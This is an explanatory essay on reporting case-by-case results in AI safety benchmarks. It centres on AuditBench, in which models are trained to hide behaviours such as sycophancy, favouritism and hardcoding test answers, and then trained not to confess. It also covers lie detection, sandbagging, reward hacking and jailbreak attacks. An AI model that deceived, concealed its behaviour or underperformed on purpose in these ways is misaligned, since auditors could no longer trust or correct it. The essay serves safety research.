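# Reporting case-by-case results and complementary methods in AI safety benchmarks

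## What an average score leaves out

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers try several methods and record how often each one succeeds. A test case might be a language model trained to have a hidden behaviour, a conversation in which a model may be lying, or a harmful request that a model should refuse. The complete results form a table with a row for each method and a column for each test case. Each cell holds the outcome of every run, or attempt, by that method on that case.

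Researchers usually average each method's success over all the test cases and rank the methods by this mean score on a leaderboard. Readers rarely see the whole table of case-by-case results.

An average score doesn't show which cases each method succeeded on. Suppose one method scores 60% and another 50%. With those same averages, the second could have succeeded only where the first did, leaving little reason to run both, or it could have caught everything the first one missed.

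### The methods in the rows

Some benchmarks compare auditing tools, which help an investigator find out what is wrong with a model. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ranks such tools by average success over models with hidden behaviours. Other benchmarks compare detectors, attacks, mitigations or, quite often, models.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect deception. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from one small model. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing earns 0.5. The standard probe from earlier work averaged 0.689, but that average hides large differences between datasets. The probe scored 0.984 on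 one dataset and 0.374, worse than guessing, on another. Choosing a single probe for all-round performance raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. When they also tried picking a probe on one half of a dataset and testing it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so at least some of the match between probe and dataset seems real.

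Attack methods are designed to make a model misbehave, typically by rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The mean score for these attacks is called the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge counted as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers use this one number to decide which attack is stronger, which model is more vulnerable and whether a mitigation helped.

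Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods meant to remove ten failures from a model, including deception and jailbreaks. A leaderboard ranked the methods by a single score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each one they computed the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They were clearly worried that an ordinary average would hide a weak result on one benchmark, so they took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares instead of adding them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 0.6 from the ordinary mean and 0 from the geometric one. This is sensible when results come in degrees and neglecting one benchmark should disqualify a method. It doesn't work for pass-or-fail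 test cases, because any method that failed a single case would score zero.

A benchmark that ranks models can average tests of very different things. The Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025, ranks models by their average over six tests. It gives equal weight to a test of how far a model will help with hazardous virology questions and a test of overconfidence on difficult exam questions. An average can also hide a low score on one test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, printed the average beside the individual scores for HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark made up of five tests. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 but scored 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 both on HarmBench and overall. Every model in the comparison scored at least 0.92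 on each of the other four tests, so averaging shrank the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5 from 0.58 on HarmBench, the one test that separated the models, to 0.14 overall.

### A table of ten test cases

In this invented example, three methods, A, B and C, each get one run on ten test cases, and a tick marks a success.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
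| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 30% |

The leaderboard ranks the methods A, B, C. Method A is the single best method, the one with the highest mean score. The term adapts "single best solver", from research on programs that solve hard search and optimisation problems. Researchers in that field have faced the same situation for decades. *Automated Algorithm Selection*, a survey by Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), reports that practically every hard problem of this sort shows performance complementarity, meaning that different programs do best on different instances.

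Someone who can use two methods will want a different quantity, the union coverage of the pair. This is the share of test cases on which at least one method in the set succeeded at least once. Write $x_{m,i} = 1$ if method $m$ succeeded on case $i$ in any of its runs, and $0$ if it never did. For a set of methods $S$ and $N$ test cases,

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{m \in S} x_{m,i}.$$

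A with B covers six cases, exactly as many as A alone. A with C covers nine. Even B with C, the two methods at the bottom of the leaderboard, cover eight, and so beat the two at the top. Adding B to A and C leaves the total at nine. (Dividing the credit for those nine cases among the three methods takes more machinery, such as the Shapley value.)

Mean scores only set limits on the union coverage of a set of methods. Union coverage can't be lower than the highest mean score in the set, and it can't exceed the sum of the mean scores or 100%, whichever is smaller. A and B could therefore cover between six and ten cases together, and the table shows that they cover six. A and C could cover between six and nine, and they cover nine. All three methods together could have covered between six and ten cases with the same leaderboard scores.

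Union coverage can also mislead when no one can tell which answers are correct. If C reports a hidden behaviour in every model it examines and happens to be right three times, an investigator who runs both A and C will not end up with nine correct answers.

### When the average is the right number

The mean score is enough to choose a method when someone can run only one and the test cases resemble the ones that will turn up later. The choice is then A, which has roughly a 60% chance of success on a new case from the same source, against 50% for B and 30% for C, though ten cases give only a rough estimate. It doesn't matter which cases each method solves. Kerschke and colleagues call this task per-set algorithm selection. They describe the big solver competitions as attempts at it, since people take the winner to be the best single program for problems like those in the competition. A company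 with the time or money for only one detector is in the same position, so C's three unusual successes don't change its choice.

It is hard to check whether the test cases resemble the later ones. Chouldechova and colleagues separate two claims that a leaderboard tends to conflate. If a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%, the new attack did better in those trials. The claim that it is a better attack is an inference about attacks, requests and models outside the trials, and it needs more support. The two rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to measure its quantity accurately. They draw a comparison with medicine, where nobody would accept a new treatment's two-year survival rate set against the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. They argue that published comparisons of attacks often have this kind of flaw.

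### Cases that every method misses

Removing case 10 would raise the mean scores to 67%, 56% and 33% without changing the order. A researcher tidying up the benchmark might well remove it because it doesn't help to tell the methods apart. The union coverage of A and C would then be 100%.

In safety work, this is probably the column to look at first, because harm gets through where all the safeguards fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate this risk for defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

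The ten-case table shows the same thing on a small scale. A misses 40% of the cases and B misses 50%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 20%, but both miss 40%. C misses 70%, so A and C would both miss about 28% if their misses were unrelated, but both miss only 10%. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails more often but in different cases, which here means working on C before B. They relied on theoretical arguments to judge which of seven ways of failing applied to each of seven alignment techniques, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the failures. Case-by-case benchmark results can support such judgements with measurements, at least for the conditions that the test cases cover.

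A column with no successes needs checking before anyone interprets it, because the hidden behaviour may never have taken hold in that model, or the judge may be rejecting correct answers. In a benchmark of attacks, by contrast, a request on which every attack failed is a good result for the defender. The union coverage of all the attacks approximates what an adversary could achieve by trying each in turn.

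### Equal averages, different patterns

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a long-standing complaint about single-number evaluation with two hypothetical self-driving cars that have similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather and occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. A regulator could license the first car for clear days, but it is much less obvious what to do with the second.

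They then looked for the same thing in real data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI agents attempted tasks borrowed from research on animal cognition. They examined 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent has to reach a reward in an open arena. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were predictable. Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern in size or distance, but it did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other, a difference that should not matter.

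The paper also tested how well an average predicts new results, using a quarter of the outcomes that the researchers had held back. Predictions based on each agent's own average were wrong 33.6% of the time. A model given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position (in front or behind) was wrong 20.6% of the time. The advantage is much smaller when measured by mean squared error (17.6% against 15.4%), so how much an average loses depends on how the predictions are scored. The setting also suited this approach, because the tasks were very simple and anyone could name the relevant features in advance. For a language model with a hidden behaviour, it is far less clear which features would correspond to size and distance.

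The follow-up, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023), describes cases where an average had misled people. One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In the case closest to that of A and C, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but missed several cancers that all six had found. Anyone choosing between the system and a radiologist by their averages would pick the system and miss those cancers.

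The article recommends that researchers break results down by the features of test cases that are likely to affect performance, and explain how they aggregated the results. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label the cases accordingly. Evaluators should release every recorded result for each system on each case, along with the information about the cases that others need for further analysis. The authors acknowledge that labelling is slow and that anyone who divides results finely enough will find patterns that are due only to chance. To guard against such patterns, they recommend using many varied test cases, correcting statistically for multiple comparisons, and choosing features in advance.

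Most of the article is about understanding one system at a time. Comparing methods for overlap needs only the filled-in table, not labels on the cases, so the most important recommendation for this purpose is to release every result. Burnell and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Some complete tables are now public, such as the individual responses of 81 models to 400 harmful requests on Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, but they are still far from universal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks in one statistical model, had to use averages because results on individual questions were not available for many of those benchmarks.

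## What case-by-case results showed in a benchmark of auditing tools

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues published a complete table of each tool's success rate on each test case, along with the averages. They planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so they know the correct answer for each case.

### How AuditBench works

The researchers trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every conversation, while others need the right trigger. For example, the Contextual Optimism models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else, and the Anti-AI Regulation models express scepticism when a user brings up specific legislation.

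They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour. Many models still confessed at this stage. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate at about 9% of test prompts for the transcript-trained models and 51% for the document-trained ones.

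So the researchers trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. Half the target models learned to imitate the rewritten answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confess less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 target models.

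An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audits each target. It can always chat with the target, set its system prompt and ask follow-up questions. After generating 25,000 tokens, the agent has to write ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 configurations, a chat-only default and 12 that each add one tool, and ran each configuration 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

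Seven of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the target's inputs and outputs. The agent can write the first words of the target's answer (prefilling), make the target write the user's next message (user sampling) or have it continue raw text outside any conversation (text completion). Each of these three tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent receives all the results. The seventh tool lets the agent read conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, has already held with the target.

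The other five are white-box tools, which use the target's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders break these down into labelled features, the logit lens turns them into likely next words, and activation oracles describe them in plain English. Two steering tools instead alter the activations to push the target towards honesty or confessing.

Every target has a planted behaviour, so the scoring does not penalise an agent for suspecting every model. Ten guesses also leave room for many wrong ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) illustrates the problem with a blind auditor, an AI model given no list of candidate behaviours. When it examined answers from AuditBench's SFT-trained targets, it described the behaviour at least partly correctly in 38% of attempts after seeing three answers, and did better with more. But when it examined the untrained Llama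 model, it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 49% of attempts under one system prompt and 53% under another.

### What the ranking hides

The scores below come from the latest version of the AuditBench paper. An error in the KTO training data had taught some target models to write the user's lines as well as their own, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and reran every experiment. The default agent's score fell slightly, from about 37% to 35.5%.

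| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The four white-box tools missing from the table all scored below the three scaffolded ones.

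On average, the agent does better without Petri, which alone would give an auditor no reason to use it, but the results for individual behaviours are mixed. Each tool had 64 runs on each behaviour, 16 on each of four models. On Defer-To-Users, where the model agrees with users who are wrong, the agent with Petri's transcripts succeeded in 41 runs and the default agent in 17. On Animal Welfare, where the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, the agent with Petri succeeded in 37 runs and the default agent in 60.

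Over these two behaviours together, the two configurations performed almost equally, with 78 and 77 successes in 128 runs each. Using the better one for each behaviour would give 101. The gaps look too large to be luck, although the researchers picked these two behaviours out of 14 as illustrations. More importantly, an auditor would have to know which behaviour the model was hiding before choosing the better tool for finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns of conversation, which an auditor could at least take into account when planning. They used Petri's default scenarios, which mostly give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, so its strengths and weaknesses might be quite different with other scenarios.

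A table that recorded only whether a tool ever found a behaviour would show none of this, because both configurations found both behaviours at least some of the time.

The researchers also describe two cases in which a single tool seemed to explain the agent's success. One is an Anti-AI Regulation model, trained on documents and then with SFT. The default agent identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, the agent succeeded in 8, because the tool brought up features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias. Activation oracles reached 14 of 16 on the same model, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion both reached 15. An auditor who already had any of these three tools would gain very little from sparse autoencoders here, even though they look worth adding when compared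 only with the default agent. This model was also one of 12 targets on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so all of these results may be somewhat too high.

The other case, Contextual Optimism, is better evidence. The default agent rarely found this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling, a black-box tool, found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT. When the target has to write the user's side of a conversation, it tends to invent users who work at Anthropic, because its training data was full of them. The agent notices this, tries out users from different AI companies and sees the favouritism. Contextual Optimism was not among the behaviours used for tuning, and the explanation suggests that the tool should also work on other behaviours that depend on who the user is. The case shows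 a gap in the whole white-box family, at least with this agent.

### Easy targets and hard ones

How the researchers trained a target matters at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs against document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% against transcript-trained models with KTO.

Scaffolded text completion ranked first because of its results on the document-trained half of the benchmark, where it scored 86.6% with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. The four groups are the same size, so its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained half. This makes sense because a model trained on plain documents about its behaviour is likely to reproduce some of that material when it continues plain text.

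White-box tools showed a different pattern. On document-trained models with SFT, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On transcript-trained models with SFT, the difference was about one point. With KTO, the tools lowered the score by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained models.

In the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools scored below the default agent, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. Each figure is an average over 14 models, so a tool could still help with one behaviour in this group and worsen results on others. But an auditor working on such a model would have little reason to expect much help from any of the tools.

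The same divide appeared in later work. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* covers techniques that compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model. One of them, SVD rank truncation, did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained targets but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

### The tool-to-agent gap

An extra tool can lower the score, which is odd because the agent keeps its ordinary chat abilities in every configuration and could ignore a tool that didn't help.

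Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigating agent. In one test, a model guessed the behaviour from a tool's output alone, given in a single prompt. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

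Agents underuse tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brings out. Agents also use prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. The scaffolded tools do better largely because the helper model does this work for the agent.

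Tools also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. This probably explains much of the drop on Animal Welfare, a behaviour that the default agent nearly always finds just by talking to the target. Honesty steering often makes targets admit to misbehaviour they don't have, which the agent then investigates. On document-trained models with SFT, the agent did 5 points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

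Agents sometimes have the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. One target model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders surfaced closely related features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of the Increasing Pep model plainly describe its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents attributed it to sycophancy.

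Each cell of the AuditBench table therefore measures how well one particular agent did with a tool. A more capable agent might fill some of the empty cells with the same tools. If an agent succeeds on different targets with two different tools, an agent given both might not succeed on all of those targets, because either tool might distract it from what it would have found with the other. AuditBench tested one added tool at a time, so its results are better evidence for running separate investigations and pooling the findings than for giving one agent every tool.

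Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested whether extra material changed how strongly Petri's auditor could provoke reward hacking, in which a coding agent cheats on an impossible task. They gave the auditor either a real codebase, as inspiration for realistic scenarios, or transcripts of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark. The codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale for one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Scores for the other two pairings were already near the bottom of the scale. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, but giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that increase. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

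### Newer tools on the same models

A low score in AuditBench may also reflect how the researchers built a tool more than the idea behind it. Honesty steering came last in the table above. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version that uses a new dataset to find the honesty direction and applies it differently. On the document-trained models, this version found the hidden behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of runs, against 35% to 39% for AuditBench's own honesty steering. The older figures seem to predate the rerun, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The new version was tested only on the easier half of the benchmark, but dropping honesty steering because of its average score would still have been a mistake.

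The introspection adapter, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, is probably the closest to a dominant method so far. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one on hundreds of models with known behaviours and gave it to AuditBench's agent. The agent reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These comparison figures don't match AuditBench's corrected results, in which the leading tool has 58.0%, and they probably predate the rerun. The adapter's lead may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

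Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 targets. This count is lenient, because one correct answer among many is enough, and six models still never described their behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on two models from an earlier auditing game that underperform on purpose, which ten detection methods had failed to catch. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't underperform on purpose. The adapter didn't identify the specific behaviour, and the false alarm rate is high, but some signal on a case that every other method missed can be more useful than raising the average by a point or two.

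*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) raises a doubt about the test cases. The study used a smaller set of AuditBench models, which Sheshadri's team had trained from Qwen 3 14B. Its method trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and checks how quickly the model learns it, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster. The method distinguished all seven models tested from the original Qwen model. But Kane and colleagues had first screened the AuditBench models, using preregistered criteria, for how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original. If a model shows its behaviour only faintly, a tool that misses it may have had very little to detect. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic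 audit, so it is unclear what it would add to them.

### Secrets and lies

Two earlier comparisons cover fewer settings and report results for each one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model, each to keep a different secret: a word that the model hints at but never says, an encrypted instruction that it follows, and the user's gender. A small auditor model then guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a tool. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the auditor guessed the instruction and the gender correctly more than 90% of the time with either prefilling or user sampling. White-box tools also helped in both settings, but less.

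One family of tools came close to dominating this comparison. The exception was the secret word, where the paper's abstract credits white-box tools with the best results, but this is weak evidence that the methods have different strengths because the result came largely from how the researchers had built the test case. According to a footnote, in an earlier draft they had trained the word-keeping model without any unrelated conversations, which filled its activations with the secret and made white-box tools unrealistically effective. After they changed the training data, none of the tools did well on direct questions in that setting, although asking for the word in another language, combined with prefilling or user sampling, helped noticeably.

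Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared a much wider range of techniques in five settings where a Claude model gives dishonest answers. Simple techniques worked best on average. Fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. For lie detection, asking the model whether its own statement was false gave an AUC of 0.82, and the best technique reached 0.88.

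Some results in individual settings differed from the overall pattern. Fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations, did not improve honesty in general but worked extremely well on a model that solved maths problems properly only when it saw a password. In another setting, Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to have harmful intentions. A single sparse-autoencoder feature that tracks the correct multiple-choice answer was a perfect lie detector in that setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that future detectors could be agents that choose a technique to fit the situation.

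Both exceptions need some caution. The researchers had ruled out using any knowledge of the test settings, but a detector that looks for the correct multiple-choice answer relies on knowing that the lies are multiple-choice answers. They were also least sure in the password setting that the wrong answers were lies, and the noise may have unlocked a suppressed ability and had little to do with honesty. In a third setting, where a model hides its real goal, asking a prompted model four times and counting it as a success if any answer was honest worked about as well as asking the model given the best-performing treatment once.

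More recent work hasn't found a dominant lie detector either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on real lies from open models barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and that larger models with only a prompt often beat them. Cooney, Africa and Irving question the test cases in *Did you lie?*, where they found that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model has come to believe the false statement, a detector that reports no lie is correct, but the results table will count it as a miss.

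## How the mix of test cases decides the ranking

When a benchmark contains several kinds of test case, the mean score weights each kind by the number of cases that the designers happened to include. Suppose $n_k$ of the $N$ cases are of kind $k$, and method $m$ succeeds on a share $s_{m,k}$ of them. Its mean score is then

$$\bar{s}_m = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, s_{m,k}.$$

The weights $n_k/N$ may reflect nothing more than which cases were easiest to make.

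Suppose tool X finds 80% of the hidden behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation but only 20% of those that need a trigger, while tool Y finds 50% of each. If 70% of the test cases are the ordinary kind, X finds 62% overall and Y finds 50%. If only 30% are, X finds 38% and Y still finds 50%. The ranking flips at an even split, where X's 30-point lead on one kind offsets its 30-point deficit on the other.

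Changing the mix of test cases can reverse the ranking of two methods only if each does better on some kinds of case, which is also when it might be worth using both. For example, AuditBench's top tool ranked first because of its results on the document-trained half of the targets.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how much the mix matters for general question-answering. The study labelled the questions in 54 existing benchmarks by subject and skill, then tested 15 open models on a selection of them. When the questions changed from science to art and sports, 29.5% of the pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. A different model also came first when the questions were limited to those relevant to an imagined legal chatbot than when they were a general mix.

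Other rankings hardly move. *StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. Under three different weightings, only the fifth and sixth of seven models changed places. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, kept the same top three when its nine measures were reweighted or replaced by their median. Both checks varied how the parts of a score were combined rather than the mix of cases, but the arithmetic is the same. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether a ranking will change, and checking takes almost no work once the results are in.

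### Checking a ranking against other mixes

Before running any method, the evaluator should divide the test cases into groups based on differences that could plausibly affect the results, such as whether a behaviour needs a trigger. The report should then give each method's score on each group, with the number of cases and a standard error.

Next, the evaluator recomputes the ranking twice, once with equal weight on each kind of case and once with the mix that users expect to meet. With two methods and two kinds, the evaluator can easily report the exact mix at which the order flips. If method X leads by $d_1$ on the first kind and trails by $d_2$ on the second, the two methods tie when the first kind makes up $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$ of the cases. Readers can then compare that share with the share in their own cases.

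Leaving out one kind of test case at a time shows whether a method's rank depends on a single group of cases. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem, left out each source of cases in turn. Without the PMR-Reddit cases, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B last in every version, so the first and last places in that ranking deserve more trust than the middle.

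Near-duplicate cases also distort the mix, because each copy counts separately towards the score. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45% were nearly identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

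Differently worded test cases can be duplicates in effect if the same methods always succeed on them. In *BenchScope* (2026), Sha and Zhao found that two of the six benchmarks in a popular leaderboard ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so one skill counted twice. When they weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. But such correlations depend on which models are compared. Two other benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 selected models and about +0.5 among all 4,576. Flagging apparent duplicates and counting each group once is therefore safer than deleting them.

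### Choosing how to combine the kinds

The right way to combine results from ordinary and triggered cases depends on what the score is for. The table scores X and Y under five combination rules, with 70% ordinary and 30% triggered cases.

| Rule | X | Y | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case counts equally | 62% | 50% | Choosing one method when future cases will have the same mix |
| Every kind counts equally | 50% | 50% | A general comparison when nobody knows the future mix |
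| Only the worst kind counts | 20% | 50% | Setting a minimum standard, or facing an adversary who picks the kind |
| Each case counts by severity, with triggered cases three times as serious | 46% | 50% | Reducing expected harm |
| Kinds won | 1 | 1 | Combining scores in units that can't sensibly be averaged |

Giving each kind of test case equal weight removes one common distortion. R-Judge asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, and its headline score, F1, combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models they scored. R-Judge's records are 52.7% unsafe, and if 90% were unsafe, the same strategy would score 0.947. If the score were instead the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy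 on unsafe records, the strategy would score 0.5 whatever the mix.

The worst-kind rule makes sense for safety, but the score can depend on very few cases, and when there are many small groups, the lowest score will often be partly due to bad luck. A milder rule can also depend heavily on a few cases. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) analysed a benchmark of 498 programming tasks that uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores more weight. For each submission, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. Anyone using such a rule should report which cases determined the result.

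Anyone who weights failures by severity has to justify the weights. In the example, Y overtakes X once a missed triggered behaviour is more than about 2.3 times as serious as a missed ordinary one, and reporting that threshold is more useful than insisting on a factor of three. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found severity weights in only 2 of 40 benchmarks. Most of the others would count an unnecessary notification and a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account as equal failures.

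Rank-based scores ignore the size of each lead, so a method that wins narrowly on many kinds of test case can beat one that wins by a wide margin on a few. The scores also depend on which other methods took part. However, they can be harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of 24 reasoning tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. The median was 13 tasks under an ordinary mean and 22 under mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task.

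*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) argued for choosing the rule for combining results according to the user's preferences. A report has to at least state its rule, because readers can rarely tell it from the score's name. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, Solanke found some composite scores that weight their parts equally and others that weight them by subject or by difficulty.

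### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, estimates the difficulty of each case and the ability of each method together. The usual version gives the probability that method $m$ succeeds on case $i$ as

$$P(x_{m,i}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the method's ability and $b_i$ is the case's difficulty, the ability at which a method succeeds half the time. The discrimination, $a_i$, measures how sharply the case separates stronger methods from weaker ones. A method one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if $a_i = 1$ and 95% if $a_i = 3$. A method one unit below succeeds 27% of the time if $a_i = 1$ and 5% if $a_i = 3$. When researchers apply the formula to the safety of models, as in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a difficult case is one where even fairly safe models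 tend to respond unsafely.

Item response theory puts methods on a common scale even if they attempted different cases, and it can make testing much cheaper. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score fairly well, at 1–3% of the usual cost.

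The formula assumes a single underlying ability, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for complementary methods. Since $a_i$ is positive, a method with higher ability has a better chance on *every* case. No values of $\theta$ can put X ahead of Y on ordinary behaviours and behind it on triggered ones. Fitting the model to that pattern would mean treating part of it as noise, probably by giving some of the cases a low discrimination. A researcher who then kept only the most discriminating cases to shorten the benchmark could lose the cases on which a lower-ranked method does best.

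Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one ability could account for the differences between models across the eight benchmarks. One ability explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, whereas three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. In an unweighted average of the eight, a model that refused more of everything could therefore gain on several benchmarks and lose on only one.

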